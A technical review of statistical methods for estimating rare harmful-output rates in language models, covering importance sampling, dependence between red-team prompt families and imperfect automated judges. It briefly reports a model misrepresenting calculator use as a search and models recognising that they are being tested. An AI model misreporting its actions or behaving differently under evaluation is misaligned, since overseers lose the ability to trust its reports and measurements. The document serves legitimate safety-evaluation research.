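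The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using prompts that had produced no harmful answers in 100 attempts. They used it to predict which of these prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts. The method predicted this as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers, and it beat importance sampling. The test measured how well the method separates riskier prompts from safer ones, so it doesn't establish that the estimated rates are accurate. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and the developers say it may not hold elsewhere. In the two-form example, blending in more of Q makes form A common but not form B, so the line would tend to give the rate for form A alone.

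Reichherzer and colleagues developed a version that needs only one blend. They use the token probabilities of each harmful answer to calculate how fast that answer becomes rarer as the blend moves towards the target, then average these rates over the harmful answers to get the slope of the line. They used 1,024 labelled answers per batch to estimate 41 failure rates for models that write code, and 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts.

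They also applied importance sampling to the same answers. Both methods did well on short expressions, which could fail in only one way. On longer functions, the results depended heavily on coverage, the share of the target's known failures that also appeared among the sampled failures. The table gives five of the twelve results as ratios to the direct count, so 1 is a perfect estimate.

| Direct rate | Coverage | Importance sampling (95% interval) | Extrapolation (95% interval) |
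|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 0.013 (0.008–0.020) | 1.31 (0.75–2.31) |
| 0.010% | 0% | 11 (0.19–52) | 0.86 (0.38–2.42) |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.041 (0.021–0.091) | 0.12 (0.058–0.26) |
| 0.39% | 90% | 1.32 (0.85–2.11) | 5.03 (3.22–8.20) |
| 0.009% | 94% | 0.80 (0.50–1.33) | 1.86 (1.15–3.07) |

The first row is a real case of a confident underestimate. Importance sampling estimated a rate of about 1.6 per million, with an interval whose upper end was 2.4 per million, but the direct count was 120 per million. Choosing the proposal by a procedure like the one Angell and colleagues used gave almost the same estimate. In the second row, one rare failure with a very large weight probably made the estimate far too high, as form B does in the example. Extrapolation avoided the largest errors, but its estimate was too low by a factor of eight in the third row and too high by a factor of five in the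 fourth.

### Sampling without a proposal

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, need no proposal. They generate many answers from the target at once, pausing at intervals to copy partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others. They adjust the weights to preserve the total probability. The estimate is unbiased whichever partial answers they copy.

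The experiment compared this method with Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, using a budget of 1,024 answers and averaging five runs. The last column gives the standard error that five direct samples of the same size would have.

| Direct rate | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, weighted ensemble | Standard error, direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.59% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
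| 3.79% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

The weighted ensemble was more accurate than importance sampling, but neither clearly improved on counting at these fairly high failure rates. The comparison is a poor test of importance sampling because the proposal hardly made failures more common. Only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of the answers sampled from it were harmful.

A second experiment is more relevant to severity scores. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model exceeded a toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The error of the importance-sampling estimate grew from 3% to 58%, all of it underestimation, because the proposal oversampled only the most toxic stories. The weighted ensemble's errors at the lowest threshold ranged from 1% to 14%. An evaluator who uses importance sampling should therefore settle the definition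 of harm first, or draw new samples when the definition changes.

### Which methods give valid limits

The estimate in the two-form example is unbiased but ten times too low in 99.9% of samples, so an unbiased estimate can't be treated as an upper limit. An interval calculated from the observed weights can fail just as often.

A valid upper limit requires a cap on the weights. Suppose no answer has a weight above W. A kind of failure with probability e under the target then has probability at least e/W under the proposal, so n answers all miss it with probability at most (1 − e/W)ⁿ. If none of the n answers is harmful, the 95% upper limit on e is about 3W/n.

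W cannot be less than 1, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 under each model, and a proposal that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely. An evaluator who doesn't know which answers are harmful therefore can't get a limit below the 3/n from direct sampling. Drawing each answer from P or Q with equal probability keeps W at or below 2, which gives a limit of 0.06% if none of 10,000 answers is harmful.

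If the evaluator assumes that the proposal makes every harmful answer at least 100 times likelier, the limit after 500 clean answers falls from 600 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. But the evaluator cannot confirm this assumption from the sample, and the code-writing experiment shows that such an assumption can be badly wrong.

The methods also differ in the access they require.

| Method | Access required | Valid 95% upper limit |
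|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | Answers only | Yes |
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | The model's parameters, usually called its weights | Only with a known cap on the importance weights |
| *Iterative Unalignment* | The parameters, and the ability to train them | Only with a known cap on the importance weights |
| Weighted ensemble | Ability to continue partial answers, and internal activity for the best results | Only approximately, in large samples |
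| Logit-path extrapolation and the method of Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities from two related models | No |

An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read the answers usually has to rely on counting.

### Checking the weights with a goodness-of-fit test

A goodness-of-fit test could help identify a bad proposal. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits the largest importance weights with a generalized Pareto distribution, the same family that evaluators fit to high severity scores. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that an estimated shape parameter above 0.5 indicates infinite variance and therefore unstable estimates. The Anderson–Darling test could check how well the fitted distribution describes the observed weights.

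A high shape estimate is a useful warning, but a low one gives little reassurance. In the two-form example, a typical sample contains 200 equally weighted harmful answers. Their effective sample size is therefore 200, the maximum, and no test on these weights can detect that form B is missing from the sample.

The evaluator could also check whether the weights of all answers, including harmless ones, average close to 1, as they should under Q. But missing form B lowers the expected average by only 0.00009, which is far too small to detect with 1,000 answers because the standard error is about 0.016.

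Using the estimated variance as a check has the same weakness. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) warns that the sample variance can look reliable even when the estimate is much too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a stronger result in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015). A rule that stops once the estimated variance is small enough will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, no matter how poor the proposal is.

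Comparing the proposal's failures with the target's in a two-sample test would require a sample of the target's failures, which are too rare to collect without drawing a very large number of outputs. Reichherzer and colleagues instead compare the estimates from importance sampling and extrapolation, since the two methods rely on different assumptions. In the first row of their results, the estimates differ by a factor of 100, a clear sign that something is wrong. In the third row, they differ only threefold, even though both are far too low.

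## Re-analysis of evaluations: dependence between prompts

Nearly all the bounds and critical values so far assume independent outputs, but outputs from red-team prompts are rarely independent. The prompts tend to come in families that share a template, topic or source, and a model that fails on one prompt in a family is more likely to fail on the others.

### Where the dependence comes from

Shared templates are the most obvious source of dependence between prompts. An evaluator who inserts 25 dangerous topics into one role-play script learns more about the script than the topics, because a model that has learned to recognise the script may refuse all 25. Paraphrases of one request are also related, but they are far from interchangeable, since rewording can change the rate of harmful answers by orders of magnitude.

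Repeated answers to one prompt show how much the model varies on that prompt, but they add no information about other prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling all the answers as though each were an independent draw. The evaluator should average the scores for each prompt, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

Adaptive search creates the strongest dependence, because a red-teamer chooses each prompt based on the previous answer. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred such attempts has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Ten failed campaigns of a hundred prompts each therefore give a 95% upper limit of 26% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Treating them as 1,000 independent prompts would instead give a limit of 0.3% on the chance that a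 single prompt succeeds.

A campaign can still provide much more evidence than a prompt. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards the model being acceptable. If unsafe models failed on 0.1% of benchmark prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. But this reasoning requires a measured success rate against models known to be unsafe, which developers almost never report.

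### The design effect

Take n outputs in families of m, each harmful with probability p. Let r be the correlation between the harmful/harmless labels of two outputs from the same family. At r = 0 they are unrelated, and at r = 1 every family is either entirely harmful or entirely harmless. The number of harmful outputs in one family has variance

mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent outputs, and the part inside is the design effect. Each output has m − 1 related outputs, and each of those adds r to the design effect. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect.

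A tiny correlation can matter when families are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, as families of about 859 questions. For differences between closely ranked models, the median correlation was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. One pair of models had a correlation of 0.036 and a design effect of 31.5. These estimates are uncertain because there are only 14 families.

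Adding outputs to existing families soon stops helping, because a family with correlation r never provides more information than 1/r independent outputs, however large it becomes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), each language model rated the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated ratings was between 0.50 and 0.93, and the ten ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

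When families differ in size, the effective sample size is smaller than the plain average family size suggests, because large families contain disproportionately many pairs of prompts. The formula should then use the size-weighted average, Σm²/Σm. For a test set of 10,000 prompts with one family of 1,000 and 360 families of 25, this average is 122.5. At r = 0.2, the effective sample size is about 395, compared with 1,724 if all the families had 25 members.

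### No failures in 400 families

Suppose an evaluator collects 10,000 outputs, 25 from each of 400 prompt families, and finds none harmful. The evaluator can then use the effective sample size in the exact binomial bound to get an approximate upper limit on the rate of harmful output.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
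| 0.05 | 2.2 | 4,545 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 1,724 | 0.17% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 769 | 0.39% |
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 0.75% |

For a model that produces a million outputs a day, a correlation of 0.2 raises the number of harmful outputs compatible with the clean test from about 300 a day to about 1,700.

This calculation is a heuristic. The design effect describes the variance of a count, while the bound depends on the probability that the count is zero, and different patterns of failure can have the same r. Here are three patterns with r = 0.2:

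| How failures cluster | 95% bound |
|---|---|
| In a fifth of families all 25 outputs share one outcome, and in the rest they are independent | 0.037% |
| Each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution | 0.089% |
| Any family with a failure has about six | 0.17% |

The third pattern is close to the worst possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the chance that a family contains at least one failure can't be lower than

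mp / [(1 − p)D + mp]

where D is the design effect. Requiring a 5% chance that all 400 families are clean gives a limit of 0.174%, almost exactly the figure from the effective sample size. So for equal families with a known r, the heuristic errs on the safe side. Kaur recommends the second pattern, the beta-binomial model, because the exact binomial formula requires a whole number of independent trials. In this example it halves the bound, but only by assuming a particular shape for the variation between families.

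The more serious problem is that r is unknown. Estimating it requires seeing whether failures occur together, and a clean sample has no failures. An evaluator must therefore take r from another model, a milder kind of harm or a pilot study, and that value may not apply to the evaluation at hand.

The last row of the first table avoids this problem. A family contains a failure with probability at least p, however dependent its outputs are, because its first output alone fails with probability p. The chance that 400 independent families all contain no failures is therefore at most (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which gives a 95% upper bound on p of 0.75% without any estimate of r. This bound is valid as long as the families are independent and each output fails with probability p.

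### Published evaluations with the correction

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that doesn't require a separate estimate of r. With s for an output's score and s̄ for the overall average, the squared standard error is

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different outputs in the same family. If outputs in the same family tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models' results on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics question in several languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

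| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 |

DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The correction for RACE-H is small, so evaluators can't assume one standard correction for every benchmark. Like the L-statistic method, the formula gives a standard error of zero when every score is zero, so it can't bound the rate of harmful output after a safety test that finds none.

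Benchmarks that generate questions automatically can have much larger design effects. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance, using an average of about 45 questions generated from each rule. Answers to questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.90, so the whole benchmark gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error for a model that answers 75% correctly from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models.

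*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured dependence in a safety evaluation of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. The audit put 350 prompts to eight models under three sets of system instructions, and a judge scored 8,830 responses from 1 to 5. Scores for responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. With about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size was about 1,716. Keough concludes that the published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

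That factor applies best to averages over all models and instructions. Shared prompts can help comparisons between models, because the effect of a prompt that is difficult for both models partly cancels in the difference between their scores. Keough repeated the comparison of three Gemini generations with a test that ranks them separately on each prompt, and the differences remained highly significant.

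The effective sample size may be even lower than 1,716. Keough wrote ten prompts for each of seven categories and had a language model generate the rest from those examples, so the 350 prompts may themselves belong to larger families of similar prompts. The correlation also describes scores across the whole scale, and only 246 responses scored 4 or more, so the effective sample size for the rate of these severe responses could be quite different.

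Kaur's reading of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how an unclear unit of analysis can make a harmful-output rate impossible to recover. The card reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

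The rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, that rate was between 0.24% and 1.2% in the sample. According to the card, one of the four prompts produced a problem in about half of its samples, which is direct evidence of correlation within a prompt.

The card is more informative than most. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total. None of the documents gave the information needed to correct for dependence. Kaur's proposed reporting template asks for the unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt, r, the effective sample size, and bounds with and without a correction for clustering. An evaluator could supply nearly all of this from data already collected, but r can't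 be estimated from a run with no harmful outputs.

### Correlation depends on the threshold

An evaluator with graded severity scores might try to estimate r from the scores themselves, since these vary even when no output is harmful. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows why this can go wrong. The relevant correlation is between indicators, which record only whether each score lies above the threshold. Noonan defines the exceedance design effect as

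D(t) = 1 + (m − 1)r(t)

where r(t) is the correlation between the indicators when the threshold is at position t in the score distribution. At t = 0.9, for example, the threshold is the 90th percentile.

In one of Noonan's examples, each family has two outputs. In half of the families, both outputs are at the same position in the distribution. In the rest, they are at opposite positions, such as the 95th and 5th percentiles. The correlation between the scores is zero because the two kinds of family cancel out. But when one output is in the top tenth, its partner is also there half the time, compared with a tenth of the time for unrelated outputs. The indicator correlation is 4/9 and the design effect is 1.44, but an evaluator who used the score correlation would make no correction.

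Noonan found a similar contrast in real data from SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying paragraph. A language model scored 11,873 questions from 1,204 paragraphs by how strongly it favoured giving no answer. The correlation between scores for questions from the same paragraph was −0.0026, effectively zero. When each score was replaced by whether it exceeded the 90th percentile, the correlation was +0.064. By comparison, random shuffling of the paragraphs produced a correlation above 0.0074 only 5% of the time.

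With about ten questions per paragraph, a within-paragraph correlation of +0.064 implies a design effect of roughly 1.6. This estimate is rough because the paragraphs come from only 35 articles and may not be independent either. The scores also do not measure harm, so the result shows that correlation can appear at a threshold, but not how large it is in safety evaluations.

In another dataset, the correlation weakened towards the tail. Noonan scored 14,041 sentences from 946 documents with a model that identifies names, then repeatedly drew whole documents totalling about 1,000 sentences. The last column shows how many independent sentences would have estimated the share of sentences scoring below each threshold equally well.

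| Threshold | Indicator correlation | Design effect | Measured effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.135 | 4.42 | 217 |
| 80th percentile | 0.083 | 3.09 | 326 |
| 90th percentile | 0.037 | 1.95 | 485 |
| 95th percentile | 0.027 | 1.69 | 621 |

A dataset therefore has no single effective sample size. The trend in this table is encouraging for evaluators who study extreme scores, but it may not continue further into the tail or hold for other datasets. If scores within a family follow a joint Gaussian distribution with any correlation below 1, the indicator correlation falls to zero in the far tail, but under some other forms of dependence it approaches a positive limit. Red-team families could well have a positive limit, since a template that defeats a model's safeguards may produce very harmful answers on every topic.

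Noonan's main theorem is inconclusive for rare harms because it assumes that the threshold stays fixed as the number of families grows, rather than becoming more extreme. Noonan also gives a guarantee that holds in finite samples for any dependence within families. For 400 clean families of 25, it limits the share of outputs above the highest observed score to about 6.1%, which is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound for 400 observations. Counting families at a threshold fixed in advance gives a bound of 0.75%.

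### What dependence does to Anderson–Darling

The Anderson–Darling statistic uses every threshold, so dependence anywhere in the score distribution affects it. Suppose the outputs really do follow the reference distribution F. For independent outputs, the weighted squared gap, multiplied by n, averages 1 at every position. Grouping the outputs into families multiplies the variance of Fₙ at position t by D(t), so the average there becomes D(t). Adding up over all positions gives

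mean of A² = ∫ D(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The mean of A² under a true null hypothesis is therefore the design effect averaged over all thresholds. *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations* (Chicheportiche and Bouchaud, 2011) derives the corresponding result for the unweighted Cramér–von Mises statistic, and adding the weight gives the Anderson–Darling version.

With families of 25 and r = 0.2 at every threshold, the mean of A² for a model that hasn't changed is 5.8, more than twice the usual 5% critical value of 2.492. The exact rate of false rejection depends on the form of the dependence. In a simple case, two outputs from the same family have identical scores with probability 0.2 and are otherwise independent. This scales the large-sample distribution of A² by a factor of 5.8, and the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 82% of the time, compared with about 91%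 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

In the same simple case, a much weaker correlation of 0.062 is enough to raise the mean of A² to the critical value, and the test then gives false alarms more than a third of the time. Collecting more families of the same size doesn't reduce this rate, and adding outputs to each family increases it.

Gleser and Moore (1983), in *The Effect of Dependence on Chi-Squared and Empiric Distribution Tests of Fit*, proved that positive dependence in a sequence of observations makes a broad class of tests reject a true null hypothesis too often. They concluded that these tests generally cannot distinguish dependence from a poor fit.

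Chicheportiche and Bouchaud demonstrated the effect in 350 simulated series of 2,500 observations each. Every series followed the reference distribution, but large values tended to occur close together, so the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests gave p-values that were much too small. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud then compared the daily returns of 376 large US companies with a single model. The ordinary Cramér–von Mises test strongly rejected the model, but a version corrected for dependence did not reject it.

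A² has a further disadvantage for harmful output because it averages over thresholds. If severity scores behaved like those in Noonan's document data, dependence would be strongest among ordinary outputs and fairly weak near the harm threshold. A count of outputs above the threshold would then need only a modest correction, but dependence among the ordinary scores would still inflate A².

Uncorrected dependence between prompts causes too many false alarms when a test is used to look for changes, and makes the upper limit too low when the test is used to calculate one. If the correlation r is 0.2 at every threshold and the stretching factor of 5.8 applies, the correct critical value for A² is about 14.5. Inverting the corrected test after 10,000 clean outputs gives an upper limit of 5.4% on the harmful-output rate, compared with 2.2% if the outputs were independent. The approximate counting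 bound at the same correlation is 0.17%.

### Tests that keep families together

To compare two models, the evaluator can shuffle whole families instead of single outputs. If the models answered different families, each shuffle reassigns entire families to the old or new model. If both answered the same families, each shuffle either swaps the two models' labels on all of a family's outputs or leaves them all unchanged, choosing separately for each family. Dependence within families then affects the real and shuffled values of A² alike, so it no longer causes false alarms.

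When both models answer the same families of prompts, this method needs at least six families to show a significant difference at the 5% level. With five families, there are 32 patterns of label swaps, and swapping every label leaves A² unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. With six, it is 3.1%. A test set built from five templates therefore can't show a significant difference, even if it has thousands of prompts.

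When comparing a single model with a known reference, the evaluator has no labels to shuffle but can draw whole families at random with replacement and measure how much the empirical distribution function varies around the original. This gives a critical value that reflects the dependence. Noonan warns that the results can be unstable with few families, uneven family sizes or rare events. Resampling also does not help bound the rate after a test that finds no harmful outputs, because the resamples will not contain any either.

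Taking one random output from each family is simpler. The remaining 400 outputs are independent, so the ordinary critical values and bounds apply, but the test is less sensitive. Suppose the outliers lie at a point that one reference output in a million reaches. With 400 independent outputs, the expected A² reaches its critical value when about 1.7% of outputs are outliers. Keeping all 10,000 outputs and using the corrected critical value of 14.5 lowers that percentage to about 0.8%. It would be 0.34% if all 10,000 were independent.

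Chicheportiche and Bouchaud's correction also keeps all the data. It estimates the dependence between observations at every pair of thresholds and simulates the statistic's distribution from those estimates. The dependence must be short-lived compared with the length of the sample, but in their own stock data it lasted an estimated 1,467 days and the sample covered only 1,256. A red-team set in which one template supplies most of the prompts would have a similar problem, because it contains too few independent families of prompts to estimate how much families differ.

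All these methods require the evaluator to know which prompts belong together. When nobody has recorded the templates or sources, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a statistical model that infers these groups from prompt embeddings. The paper reports better predictions on held-out data across several benchmarks. But similar wording is only a proxy for correlated failure, and two prompts that look unrelated may exploit the same weakness.

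Evaluators can avoid much of the loss by writing more families. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 problems from a mathematics benchmark. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. Pilot results on 15 other questions predicted the ratio between the two designs closely on average, so evaluators can plan for dependence when the outcome is common enough to measure in a pilot.

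In the example with 400 families and r = 0.2, even an unlimited number of outputs per family would raise the effective sample size only from 1,724 to 2,000. Reaching 10,000 would take either 2,320 families with 25 outputs each (58,000 outputs in total) or 10,000 families with one output each.

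## Observation of deployed systems: real traffic and imperfect judges

Logs from a deployed model come from the deployment distribution, so an evaluator who samples them at random doesn't have to assume that test prompts resemble real ones. The samples can also be very large. But nobody can read millions of conversations, so an automated judge has to assign nearly all the labels. When harmful outputs are rare, the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber them.

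### Rates published from live traffic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. These figures indicate how common such prompts are, but not how often ChatGPT answers them badly. OpenAI reports that an update reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%, but it gives neither the old rate nor the new one.

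Three other studies come closer to measuring a harmful-output rate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude could distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT's replies.

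| Study and example | Unit | Sample | Judge | Rate | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, signs of suicidal thoughts | Message | Not stated | Automated detection | 0.05% | No interval; estimates may change materially |
| Sharma and colleagues, severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversation | 1,499,397 | Claude Opus 4.5, after screening by a smaller model | 0.076% | 95% interval for sampling error |
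| Anthropic, sycophancy | Conversation seeking personal advice | 37,657 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | The judge may misclassify conversations |
| Williams and colleagues, unsafe replies about self-harm | Reply | About 700,000 conversations | GPT-5 Thinking | 0.0037% | Standard error for sampling |

The choice of denominator can change a rate greatly. Only about 6% of the conversations in Anthropic's sample sought personal advice, so the 9% sycophancy rate among them amounts to about 0.5% of all sampled conversations.

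Large samples reduce sampling error but not other errors. The 95% interval for Sharma and colleagues' figure of 0.076% runs from about 0.072% to 0.081%. But on separate data, their screening model discarded almost 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it missed the same share of severe cases here, the rate would be 0.086%, which is outside the interval. The main judge exactly matched a person's ratings in 74% of 50 conversations, but 50 is far too few to show whether a judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand.

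Definitions can matter even more. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes two analyses of images that the chatbot Grok posted on X around New Year 2026. The New York Times estimated conservatively that 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center counted 12,995 such images in a sample of 20,000, or 65%. The two estimates differ by 24 percentage points, far more than the sampling error on the Center's figure, which is less than one point.

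The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the group extrapolated to more than 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a Gemini vision model to judge apparent age in a separate collection of over 20,000 images, and estimated that 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. AI Forensics also checked 100 images by hand to confirm its figures on clothing. A check of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points for a share near 50%, and would include only about two images from a 2% category.

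### Why a red-team rate is not a deployment rate

Red-team prompts are chosen to provoke failures. To see how they relate to deployment, divide prompts into types. If type k makes up a share sₖ of traffic and the model fails on a share qₖ of those prompts, then

p = Σ sₖqₖ

Suppose the model fails on 2% of prompts of one type, and that type makes up one in 10,000 prompts. These prompts add 0.0001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the overall rate, or two harmful outputs a day if the model produces a million outputs a day. A test made up entirely of such prompts would give a rate of 2%. Ordinary prompts could still produce more harmful outputs in total. If the model fails on one in 100,000 of them, they add about ten a day.

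Williams and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison for GPT-5.4. The "challenging prompts" in the table come from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.

| Category | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in production | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
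| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The ratio varies too much for a single conversion factor to work. The two rates can also move in opposite directions from one model to the next. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, unsafe sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the challenging prompts but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies in production.

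A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests.

### Reweighting by prompt type

An evaluator who knows the failure rate for each type of prompt can use the formula to correct for a different mix. In Anthropic's study, relationship questions made up 12% of the advice conversations and had a sycophancy rate of 25%. The overall rate was 9%, so the rate for all other topics must have been about 6.8%. If the share of relationship questions doubled to 24%, the overall rate would rise to about 11.2%.

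This works only if the tested prompts represent their type. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built its mental-health tests around cases that existing models handled poorly. On one such test, unsatisfactory replies fell from 73% to 8% after the October 2025 update, an 89% reduction, but OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real traffic. Multiplying the 8% by the 0.01% of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania would therefore not give the rate of unsatisfactory replies in deployment.

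Reweighting fails completely for a type that nobody has tested. Its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the upper limit has to include its whole share of traffic, s₀:

p ≤ Σ sₖUₖ + s₀

Here Uₖ is the upper limit for each tested type, with the permitted error divided among the types. If 0.1% of traffic belongs to untested types, the overall limit can't be lower than 0.1%, even after billions of clean outputs on the other types. Prompt Risk Control's correction for a changed mix has the same limitation. An evaluator can use live prompts to estimate s₀, but 30,000 prompts that all belong to known types only show that s₀ is below about 0.01%. At a million outputs a day, that still allows 100 harmful ones daily.

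### Forecasts made before release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave in deployment by replaying real traffic. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and used a judge to count misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after that model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

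OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. Among categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. But for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, because many rates hardly changed.

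Twelve of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low, so the forecasts can't serve as upper limits. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2.

A confidence bound wouldn't have prevented this error, because it would have applied to the simulation, which differed from the real deployment. The study used about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. If the forecast drew on all of them, it was based on about three cases of calculator hacking, and the exact binomial upper bound is about 3.9 per 100,000, roughly a ninth of the observed rate.

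The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the production system. Without them, changes in the prompts would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. The researchers think the software problem can be fixed, but OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when public WildChat conversations replaced recent ChatGPT traffic, so outside auditors can make useful but rougher forecasts.

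These comparisons also can't reveal harm that the judge misses, because it would be missing from both the forecast and the observed rate.

### How an imperfect judge distorts a rare rate

A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful outputs it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless outputs it leaves unflagged. The flagged rate is

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁴, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99.9%. Among a million outputs:

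| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful outputs | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless outputs | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The flagged rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged outputs are harmful. OpenAI makes the same point about its mental-health estimates, comparing them to tests for rare diseases.

If the evaluator knows both error rates, solving for p gives the correction:

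p = [f − (1 − Sp)] / (Se + Sp − 1)

The correction is extremely sensitive to specificity. The table applies it to the same flagged rate, with sensitivity fixed at 90%.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | Below zero |
| 99.90% | 1.0 |
| 99.91% | 2.1 |
| 99.95% | 6.6 |
| 100% | 12.1 |

By comparison, changing the assumed sensitivity from 80% to 100% moves the corrected rate only from 1.1 to 0.9 per 10,000.

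Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a very large number of human labels. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 outputs that people have labelled harmless, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 99.82% to 99.95%. The corrected rate could then be from zero to about 6.8 per 10,000. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true rate would take about ten million outputs that people have labelled harmless.

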